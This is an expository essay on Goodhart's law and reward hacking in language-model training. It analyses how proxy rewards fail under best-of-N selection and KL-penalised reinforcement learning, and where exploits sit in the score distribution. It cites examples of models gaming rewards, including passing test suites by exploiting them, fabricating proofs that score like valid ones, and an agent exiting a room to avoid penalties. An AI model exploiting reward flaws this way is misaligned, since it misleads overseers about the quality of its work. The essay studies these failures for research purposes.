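# Goodhart effects and where reward exploitation appears in the score distribution

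## Proxy rewards, score distributions and the four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and it was later popularized as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure used in machine learning is usually a reward, a number representing the quality of a system's output, and training or selection optimizes for it. A language model trained this way can increase its reward without doing better work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and an output that earns its reward through a flaw in the scoring is an exploit.

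When a model's possible answers to one question are ranked by reward, the exploits are sometimes among the suspiciously high scores, where most people would look for them. They can also be in the middle of the ranking, share a score with honest answers, or take the form of a slight inflation in every answer. Which of these happens depends on how the reward goes wrong, and the ways it can go wrong are usually described as four "Goodhart effects".

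### How outputs get their scores

Developers want true quality, which is how good the output is by the intended standard, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train on a stand-in, the proxy reward.

The classic proxy is a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single score for the whole answer, and adjust the model until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The labels are also relative,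 and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, since both answers may be wrong.

Two other kinds of scorer are now common, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, discusses them alongside the first. One replaces the human labellers with an AI judge, whose blind spots pass into the reward. The other is a verifier, an automatic check that passes or fails the output, such as a test suite or a matcher for the final answer to a maths problem. Rubrics fall somewhere between the two. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a second language model checks the answer against each criterion on a list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

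A reward model can give almost every answer a different score, so we can examine answers at many points along the score distribution. A pass/fail verifier gives only two scores, so all passing answers share the top one.

### How selection and training push toward high scores

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The model itself does not change. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the density of the winner's rank as N·u^(N−1), where u is an answer's rank by proxy reward among the model's possible answers to a prompt, running from 0 to 1. The winner therefore comes from the top 1% of answers with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for N = 16, about 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. Even if a reward model is sound on the bottom 99% of answers, its errors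 in the top 1% could decide nearly everything the user receives when N is large.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-reward outputs become more frequent. Without a constraint, training could move the model arbitrarily far from its starting point to increase the reward, so developers usually subtract a penalty for that movement. The penalty is a multiple β of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the initial model's. Zhang and colleagues state that the optimal trained model gives each output its initial probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimization pressure.

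A made-up example shows how strongly that exponential can amplify an exploit as β falls. Suppose the initial model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers, and the proxy rates the exploit one point above everything else. The exploit then makes up about 0.03% of the trained model's answers with β = 1, 1.5% with β = 0.2, and 69% with β = 0.1. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar toy model, in which the scorer overrates a rare set of bad outputs. They call the exponential form a simplifying assumption, and real training runs only approximate it.

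Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard picture, in which the learned reward keeps rising with optimization strength while real preference levels off and may then drop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements.

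### The four effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with a "regulator" who wants some goal but can only see a metric, and so keeps whatever scores above a threshold on it. The paper adds subtypes to the four categories Garrabrant had already proposed.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting high scorers picks out lucky cases as well as good ones, so the selected cases are predictably worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest team will be less skilled than its height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also mild, because in their model the goal is still higher among high scorers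 than elsewhere, though how far this holds depends on the distribution of the noise.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer applies. The paper distinguishes two subtypes. In "model insufficiency", the metric was a simplification fitted to ordinary cases, and terms that were negligible in those cases become large in extreme ones. In "change in regime", the metric may be right for the ordinary region, but a different relationship holds in the extreme one. For example, a wind gauge's readings track storm damage until the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance, after which it reads too low. For a reward model, the corresponding danger is an answer unlike anything in its comparison data.

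*Causal* Goodhart needs an intervention. Umbrellas and rain go together, and yet carrying an umbrella will not make it rain, to borrow the example in Demski and Garrabrant. Here Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three routes:

- The regulator acts on a shared cause of goal and metric. A teacher drills general test-taking skill, which lifts marks on two tests that used to go together, and the remaining link between the two weakens.
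- The regulator fixes a variable on the path from goal to metric, and the metric then stops responding to the goal.
- The regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

The paper classifies a Goodhart effect as causal only when the regulator intervenes. If the regulator overlooks an extra cause of the metric but only *selects* on the metric, the effect is regressional or extremal. Taken literally, this definition puts one familiar fault of reward models in two categories. A reward that favours long answers causes a regressional or extremal problem under best-of-N, which only chooses among answers the model already gives, and a causal problem under reinforcement learning, which makes the model write longer answers. Most writers on reward hacking ignore this distinction and call a problem causal whenever the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without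 producing it. Their looser usage is more convenient for asking where exploits appear in the score distribution.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent with its own aims. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and arranges beforehand for high scorers to serve the agent's purposes. The paper links this to Campbell's law, the claim that indicators used for social decisions attract corruption. In a "cobra effect", the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the metric. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The paper separates normal cobra effects, where the agent changes the causal structure (as by breeding snakes), from non-causal ones, where the agent selects hard on the metric and so triggers an extremal effect or worsens a regressional one. A language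 model that games a test suite because training rewarded passing tests looks like a cobra effect.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the regressional effect tends to appear first as optimization grows stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial effects. They offer this as a rough generalisation and give no data. They are also unsure whether a system that seizes control of its own reward signal is an example of the extremal effect, the causal effect or a fifth kind.

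### Two objections to the list

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the regressional effect is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Suppose taller basketball players are better on average, even at extreme heights. Height was then an imperfect guide to skill before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide at seven feet than at six. Calling this Goodhart's law would reduce the law to the familiar point that imperfect measurement gives imperfect results. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond this irreducible error, though it grants that people may underestimate how large the error is.

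This objection is a good one, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and their simple regressional model contains no such collapse. Later theorists have largely avoided the dispute by classifying cases by outcome. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a third, benign case in which optimization stays useful. Which case holds depends on how common extreme values are in the difference between proxy and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) says that the four-part list separates cases but does not fully formalise them.

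*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad. It includes executives who inflate reported earnings, a tax schedule with a perverse step, and a machine that tampers with its own reward. Manheim replied in a comment on the post that the paper itself had marked this category as the least clear. He later took the view that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who caused it but not how it appears in the scores.

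### Four places an exploit can occupy

An exploit is in the **upper tail** if it is among the small share of outputs with the highest proxy rewards, scoring above nearly all honest work. The one-in-10,000 exploit described earlier is in the upper tail, at least before training.

In a **shift of the whole distribution**, every output gains some unearned reward, so the exploits don't form a separate group. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning with a proxy built from four surface features of the text. The distributions of all four moved upward, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

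Exploits in the **middle of the range** score higher than poor attempts but lower than good ones. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* relays an anecdote about a programmer teaching an agent to cross a room. The agent lost points for blundering about, success was hard to reach, and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to walk straight out. This earned it a score of zero, which was better than an honest but clumsy attempt would earn and worse than success.

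The last place exploitation can appear is in a **tie with honest success**. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated one that receive the same score. With a pass/fail verifier, successful exploits normally tie with honest successes.

It is tempting to match the four effects to the four places one for one. The first guesses would go roughly as follows.

| Effect | First guess at the place | What would count against the guess |
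|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Upper tail, as lucky overrated outputs more than outright exploits | True quality falling among the very highest scores |
| Extremal | Upper tail, beyond a point where quality turns down | Exploits at ordinary scores |
| Causal | Shift of the whole distribution | The rewarded feature confined to a few outputs |
| Adversarial | A tie with honest success, or wherever suits the agent | Exploits that stand out at the top although the agent could have hidden them |

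These hypotheses are shaky. None of the effects points specifically to the middle of the score range, so the list fails to cover one of the four places. The adversarial row excludes almost nothing, as one would expect from Manheim's reply. The scorer may also matter more than the effect. A causal exploit might shift every score under a reward model, but under a test suite it can only produce a pass.

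### High compared with what

A reward of 7 is high or low only relative to some set of outputs, so an exploit's position in the score distribution can depend on which set is chosen.

The exploit with a frequency of one in 10,000 scores in the top 0.01% of the initial model's answers. After training with β = 0.1, it accounts for 69% of answers, so its score is now the median. That score is therefore typical for the trained model but extreme compared with the initial model's scores.

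Pooling scores across prompts can also mislead. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, so adding the same constant to every score on one prompt changes no comparison, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and training does not fix that constant. Suppose a reward model scores answers to a cooking question between 2 and 4 and answers to a tax question between −3 and −1. If equal numbers of each are pooled, the cooking answers fill the top half. An exploit that beats every other answer to the tax question then falls in the bottom half of the pool. Best-of-N would still pick it whenever it was sampled, because best-of-N depends only on ranks within a prompt, as Gui and colleagues stress.

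### Why the place matters

Judging true quality takes people who know the subject. Dandapanthula and colleagues give the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer checking a brief. Lambert puts the cost of collecting human preference data well into the hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, so experts can read only a small sample. A random sample of the model's ordinary output will probably miss a rare exploit. For example, 100 outputs would include a one-in-10,000 exploit about 1% of the time. The natural alternative is to read the highest-scoring outputs, because best-of-N returns these and training makes them more common.

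Having an expert read the highest-scoring outputs works well for finding exploits in the upper tail. If the whole distribution has shifted, the top outputs look much like the others, and comparing them with the initial model's outputs is more informative. If exploits tie with honest successes, sorting by score doesn't separate them, so the expert reads passing outputs at random. If an exploit scores in the middle of the range, the expert reaches it only after reading all the better answers above it.

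## Theory of independent errors: when a very high score still indicates quality

In the simplest model of a flawed reward, each output's score is its true quality plus an error independent of that quality, S = Q + X. Knowing how good an output is therefore doesn't help predict its error. Real exploits often break this assumption, as when bad answers flatter the user more than good ones do. The model is still useful because it isolates the damage that random error alone can do.

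### Normal errors

Suppose quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero. An output with score s could have any quality q, provided its error was s − q. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

e^(−q² / 2Var(Q)) × e^(−(s − q)² / 2Var(X)).

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents, and completing the square in q gives another normal distribution, whose mean is

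expected quality at score s = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(X)).

The variance of quality given the score is Var(Q) × Var(X) / (Var(Q) + Var(X)), whatever the score. Expected quality is the score shrunk toward the average by a constant factor, the square of the correlation between score and quality. This shrinkage is the exact form of the regressional effect. The highest-scoring output is, on average, overrated by the most points, but it also has the highest expected quality.

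If both variances are 1, expected quality is half the score, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. An output that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.5 and a 24% chance of being worse than average. An output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 and only about a 0.2% chance of being worse than average. An expert who read the top-scoring outputs would find that their scores overstate their quality, but that almost none of them are bad.

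Training on the reward does no harm here either. The optimal trained model weights each output by e^(S/β), which factors into e^(Q/β) × e^(X/β). Since quality and error start out independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, so the trained model is exactly as good as one trained with the same β on a perfect reward. In the example, average quality rises to 1/β while the average score rises to 2/β. Half of the gain in score is therefore error, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point is twice what it would be with a perfect reward.

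### A few large errors

In a variant of this example with only the error distribution changed, 99% of errors still have a standard deviation of 1, but the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. The large errors are as likely to be negative as positive, and they are equally common among good and bad outputs.

| Score | Expected quality, normal errors only | Expected quality with 1% large errors | Chance that the error is from the large group |
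|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 7% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 91% |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 99.99% |

Up to a score of about 4, the two rewards are nearly indistinguishable. Expected quality peaks at about 1.9, near a score of 4.3, and then falls sharply. To score 8 with an ordinary error, an output would need a quality of about 4 and an error of about 4, both of which are extremely rare. A score of 8 is far more likely to come from an average output with a large error.

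Only about 0.28% of outputs score above 6, so a random sample would contain few of them, but best-of-256 draws at least one about half the time. Over 99% of these high-scoring outputs carry a large error. This is still a case of Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional effect, since the score is quality plus noise. The first guess about that effect was that the highest-scoring outputs would be overrated but still the best, which is true for normal noise but not for this noise.

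When errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores is never worse on average than picking at random. A better output needs less luck to clear any given threshold, so the outputs above it are at least as good on average as outputs in general. The same argument works for best-of-N and for the exponential weighting, because both favour higher scores throughout. Selection can still bring no improvement, and strong selection can do worse than moderate selection.

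### How heavy the tail has to be

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. The mixture above is strictly light-tailed, because its large errors are still normal. Past a score of about 7.5, expected quality starts to climb again, but only by about 0.01 per point, so it would take a score of about 190 to get back to the earlier peak, which is too high to matter in practice. For a similar practical reason, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. The rewards of a language model with a limited context can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because the model has finitely many possible outputs.

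Kwa and colleagues prove one theorem for each kind of tail. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of quality and that selection keeps every output scoring above a threshold. The heavy-tail theorem requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one huge error. Power-law and log-normal distributions meet this condition. The theorem also requires quality to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these conditions, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

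The proof goes through the ways in which an output can clear a high threshold t:

- Its quality is very poor and its error exceeds even t by a wide margin, which is too rare to matter.
- Its quality is unremarkable and its error is close to t. The error's tail is so flat out there that a somewhat better output has hardly any advantage, so quality keeps its original distribution.
- Its quality and error are both moderately large, which is rarer than one enormous error.
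- Its quality alone is close to t, which is rarer still because quality has the lighter tail.

Nearly all the selected outputs are therefore of the second kind. In the light-tail theorem, the chance of an error above x + 1, divided by the chance of one above x, must fall to zero as x increases. Normal errors satisfy this. If quality also has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit.

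El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same model to study the correlation between score and quality among the top fraction α of scores. With normal errors, this correlation falls toward zero as α shrinks, but very slowly. It stays well above zero until α is roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. For an overall correlation of 0.99, that is about one output in 50 billion. Expected quality keeps rising even as the correlation falls. The correlation falls because the selected outputs are so similar in quality that noise accounts for more of the remaining differences in score.

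With power-law errors, by contrast, the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top scores if quality is limited to a fixed range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this intuitively. A low-quality output needs a larger error to clear the selection threshold, and the larger the error needed, the further a power-law error tends to overshoot it, so the worst of the selected outputs tend to have the best scores. Their rule of thumb is to select at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs, where ρ is the overall correlation. The strictest safe selection is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

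Those figures assume power-law errors and a limited range of quality, so they shouldn't be applied to every reward. When quality also has a power-law tail, the damage can start much later. In one numerical example, it appears only around the top one in four million, whereas under the rule of thumb it would appear near the top one in 256. If the error has a thinner power-law tail than quality, the correlation among top scores approaches 1.

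They also report a numerical result for log-normal errors in which expected quality rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The heavy-tail theorem applies here because log-normal errors are subexponential and quality is bounded, so average quality must eventually return to its starting value. The second rise is therefore either temporary or a numerical artefact.

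### Three outcomes when quality has a maximum

Many tasks have a best possible result, such as a correct answer, so their quality is bounded. Gui and colleagues show that when quality is bounded and error is independent, the outcome at extreme scores depends only on the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail.

In a simple case, an answer is either wrong (quality 0) or correct (quality 1). Suppose half of all answers are correct and one of them scores 9. It is either correct with an error of 8 or wrong with an error of 9, so the score is evidence of correctness only to the extent that an error of 8 is more likely than an error of 9. The table compares normal errors with Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, and Student-t errors, whose tails follow a power law.

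| Error distribution | Likelihood of an error of 8 relative to 9 | Share correct at extreme scores | Effect of a larger N in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 4,900 | approaches 100% | keeps helping, ever more slowly |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | levels off at 73% | stops helping |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.6 | returns to 50% | helps up to N = 11, then hurts |

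With normal errors, the likelihood ratio between a correct and an incorrect answer grows without limit as scores rise, so eventually only a correct answer is a credible explanation. With Laplace errors, the ratio stays at 2.7 however high the score, so quality reaches a plateau. With Student-t errors, it falls toward 1, and even a score of 100 is barely evidence that the answer is correct.

With a best N of 11, expected quality starts to decline at roughly the 91st percentile, well short of the extreme top, because best-of-11 mostly returns answers from the top tenth of the distribution. The best N is between 22 and 24 with five degrees of freedom, and 5 with one. Gui and colleagues find that the size of the errors has little effect on the best N and mainly changes how much quality there is to gain or lose.

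A high overall correlation doesn't remove the problem. In their simulations with N up to 512, quality declined for Student-t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom at every correlation tested, from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, though the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

Gui and colleagues prove that if any share of power-law errors is mixed into otherwise well-behaved ones, quality returns to the average as N grows. A smaller share only means that this happens at a larger N. If one output in 10,000 gets such an error, the quality of best-of-100 changes by at most 1% of the quality range, and a test on pools of 100 answers would probably find nothing wrong. Testing on a pool of answers therefore cannot show that a reward is safe for an N larger than the pool.

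### Why a KL penalty fails under heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous reward while staying very close to the original model, so the KL penalty does little to prevent this.

Their construction starts from the initial model. Pick a high reward t, and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, where c is some fixed number. Scale the probabilities of all other outputs down slightly to compensate. Outputs that score more than t, produced with probability c/t, add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence of the new model is at most about

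(c/t) × log(1 / probability that the initial model scores above t).

For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so dividing by t sends the whole expression to zero. The average reward still rises by at least c while the penalty vanishes, and since c was arbitrary, the gain can be as large as one likes.

As a made-up example, suppose the initial model scores above t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Aiming for scores above 100,000 instead, with probability one in 10,000, adds the same 15 points with only 0.0024 nats, so the more extreme exploit requires less divergence. With an exponential tail, where the initial model scores above t with probability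 e^(−t), both versions would require about 10 nats and add about 10 points, so the more extreme exploit would have no advantage.

If true quality is light-tailed under the initial model, the largest possible rise in average quality goes to zero as the KL divergence does. So there are models with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no penalty, and no real improvement. The result carries over to language models because text generation appends one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some token-by-token model can reproduce any chosen distribution over outputs.

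In such a model, the exploits are at the extreme top of the score distribution. Nearly all of its outputs match the initial model's, and perhaps one in 10,000 has a gigantic score. Sorting by reward would reveal the problem at once. A commenter made this point on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the same theorem, arguing that training has to sample these outputs to learn them and that rewards that large should be trivial to spot as outliers. A coauthor called this a fair criticism and softened a claim about detection from "could be impossible" to "could be difficult", but still worried about future training methods in which people could not observe the outliers.

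The theorem also proves only that these models exist, not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that in the plain version, with a fixed β, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a target value, as some developers do. Training then favours whichever change raises the reward within that limit, so further gains require reducing divergence somewhere. Once the reward from exploits is large, giving up some quality lowers the reward less than making the exploits rarer.

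A bounded or light-tailed reward removes the source of the problem, but it can have a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the penalty, replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the made-up example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the exploits above 1,000 and about 16 for those above 100,000, so the more extreme exploits now receive the larger penalty. The paper's guarantee covers tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law. It limits how far the proxy reward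 can inflate but does not ensure that the outputs improve.

### The objection from dependence

Answers usually get extremely high scores by some specific means, such as confident nonsense or text that triggers errors in the reward model, and those means tend to affect quality as well. If so, the dependence between error and quality is probably a greater danger than the very large random errors that a heavy tail produces.

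The catastrophic Goodhart paper mostly agrees. A co-author wrote in the comments on the forum post that independence is "pretty unrealistic" and that there is no obvious way to weaken it. The paper supports this with an example in which unbiased normal errors affect only middling outputs, and strong selection then achieves nothing. In its summary, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* calls independence the weakest part of the earlier work and says that the new KL theorem doesn't need it.

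This answer is correct for heavy-tailed rewards, which make a KL penalty useless as protection even without independence. But the theory's reassuring result, that quality can keep rising when errors are light-tailed, does rely on independence, and this is the result a developer would want to use.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, tried to recover some of it. They let quality and error be jointly normal with covariance c, and find that expected quality among outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

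m × (Var(Q) + c) / (Var(Q) + Var(X) + 2c),

provided quality varies more than error. Setting c = 0 gives the shrinkage factor from the start of this section. With a quality variance of 2 and an error variance of 1, the factor is 0.67 when c = 0, falls to 0.6 when c = 1, and rises to 1 when c = −1. Quality keeps improving in every case, and they conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

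That conclusion is too broad. Jointly normal variables have a straight-line relationship, so a reward that tracks quality among ordinary outputs must track it equally well at the top. The model therefore excludes the case people worry about, in which the relationship holds for ordinary outputs but breaks down for extreme ones. Selection fails in the example with errors only on middling outputs, even though its tails are also light.

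Their second case combines exponentially distributed quality with power-law errors that tend to be larger when quality is lower. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls to zero, the worst possible value. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the reverse of the pattern under independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for a collapse to the minimum, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used it for any negative correlation among the top scores, so a return to the average counts as strong in the 2024 paper but weak in the 2025 one.

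Some evidence also suggests that dependence matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined open reward models whose scores looked light-tailed. If the errors were also independent, their theorem would rule out overoptimization. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed overoptimization with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this, because pushing a model toward high error may bring out features of its answers that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors.

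## Theory of errors confined to part of the score range

The previous section mostly covered models in which error affects good and bad answers alike. In the extremal effect, a reward model is reliable over most of its range but wrong in one part. Demski and Garrabrant compare this effect to extrapolating beyond the data, and the regressional effect to interpolating. They think the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization grows.

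A calibration curve gives the average true quality, Q(u), of the answers at each proxy-reward rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. (In the previous section, Q meant the quality of a single output.) If a higher score always means a better answer on average, the curve rises throughout. Under the extremal effect, it rises and then falls. The definition allows error to depend on quality.

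### How much each part of the ranking counts

An answer at rank u wins a best-of-N draw if the other N − 1 answers all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be the winner, which gives the density N·u^(N−1) from the first section. The average quality of best-of-N is therefore

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N in this way, and Gui and colleagues build on its set-up. Best-of-N gives the band from rank a to rank b a weight of b^N − a^N, because the highest-scoring answer ranks below b only if all N answers do.

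| Band of ranks | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 (top 1%) | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 9% | 30% | 67% | 52% | 8% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 10% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose quality is Q(u) = u, except in one band where every answer is worthless. The next table gives V(N) for a sound reward and two faulty ones.

| N | Sound reward | Top 1% worthless | Ranks 0.4 to 0.6 worthless |
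|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The fault in the middle covers twenty times as many answers as the fault at the top. It lowers quality by a fifth when the user takes a single answer, but has almost no effect from N = 16 on. The fault at the top lowers quality by 2% for a single answer and by over 90% at N = 256. Errors throughout the middle and upper ranks therefore reduce quality under weak selection, but only those near the top do so under strong selection. At N = 16, errors matter most in the 0.9 to 0.99 band, where scores are high but not unusual.

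So an exploit that scores in the middle of the range does little harm under strong best-of-N, provided the model also produces better answers that outrank it. On a hard prompt, the model may not produce any. The agent that learned to walk out of the room scored in the middle of the possible range, but near the top of its own attempts.

### When a fault at the top becomes visible

Two calibration curves that agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of ranks give different results only when the winner comes from that fraction. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ. Gui and colleagues conclude that V(N) can differ by at most this probability times the range of possible quality. For a fault in the top 1%, the difference is at most 5% of the range at N = 5 and 63% at N = 100. The fault therefore has little effect on V(N) until N approaches 1/δ.

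The best N can come much earlier than that. In the example with a worthless top 1%, quality peaks at 0.81 when N is 9 or 10. Each extra sample adds roughly 1/N² to quality under the sound reward, and the fault removes about δ, so the two balance near N = 1/√δ. If only the top one in 10,000 answers were worthless, quality would peak near N = 100 and be only half a percentage point lower at N = 200. A developer would need a very large test to notice that decline, but by N = 10,000 most of the quality would be lost. The 1/√δ formula depends on the straight-line curve in this example, but whenever the fault is small and severe, quality is likely to peak early, decline slowly at first, and collapse much later.

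Standard reward-model benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such a fault because many of them measure how often the reward model prefers the better of two answers. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%, so a total failure on those pairs can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. The previous section's warning about testing on a limited pool also applies well beyond power-law errors. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve there is another that gives nearly the same results up to a chosen N and then returns to its own average quality.

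### Best-of-N declines only if the calibration curve does

Adding one more sample changes the result only if the newcomer beats the current winner. For a given rank u, the newcomer moves the winner from below u to above it with probability u^N × (1 − u), since the first N answers must all fall below u and the newcomer above it. The gain from the extra sample is therefore

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u),

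where dQ(u) is the rise in average quality at rank u. The weights are never negative, so if the curve rises everywhere, every extra sample helps. They are largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is the 80th percentile for N = 4 and about the 98.5th for N = 64.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version, in which V(N) never has more turning points than the calibration curve. If the curve has a single peak, so does V(N), and a developer can stop at the first N where another sample no longer helps. V(N) can have fewer turning points than the curve because best-of-N can smooth them out. For example, the curve with worthless middle ranks falls at 0.4 and recovers at 0.6, but its V(N) rises throughout.

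Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim. Their theorem says that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, V(N) is either monotone or has exactly one turning point. That would leave four possible patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. As stated, the theorem is wrong, and a made-up curve with four steps is enough to show it. Let quality be 0 below rank 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, 0 from 0.9 to 0.999, and 1 in the top 0.1%. Then

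V(N) = (0.9^N − 0.5^N) + (1 − 0.999^N),

which climbs to 0.61 at N = 3, drops to about 0.05 near N = 45, and is back up to 0.95 by N = 3,000. Such a curve is artificial, but averaging over prompts can produce several turns too. Gui and colleagues give the case of easy prompts whose curves peak at low ranks and hard prompts whose curves peak at high ones. A developer who relied on the single-peak theorem would then risk stopping at the wrong peak.

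Khalaf and colleagues simulated the simple case of one fault at the top of the score range. They had a small language model write 60,000 answers to one prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set true quality equal to this proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where they made true quality fall as the proxy rose. Under best-of-N, true quality first rose with N and then fell. When the fault covered only the top 5%, choosing randomly among the N answers with a tuned preference for higher scores gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-N, from about N = 50 on. Because the decline was built into the simulation, it shows what a fault of this kind would do, but not how common such faults are. Tuning the preference requires true-quality scores for a sample of answers.

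### Noisier scores for poor answers

A calibration curve can turn downward without a sharp break in the reward. Normal errors were harmless in the previous section because they had the same spread for every answer. Suppose instead that half of all answers are correct (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0), and that the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones.

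A correct answer needs an error of four standard deviations to score 5, whereas a wrong answer needs only two and a half. The share of answers that are correct is 67% at a score of 2, 45% at 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. It drops below the overall average at about the 95th percentile of scores. Best-of-N does best at N = 3, where it returns a correct answer 59% of the time, but this falls to 40% at N = 16, 16% at N = 64 and 3% at N = 256. Under independent errors, selecting for high scores was never worse on average than picking at random. Here it is much worse at large N, even though the errors are normal and average zero for both kinds of answer.

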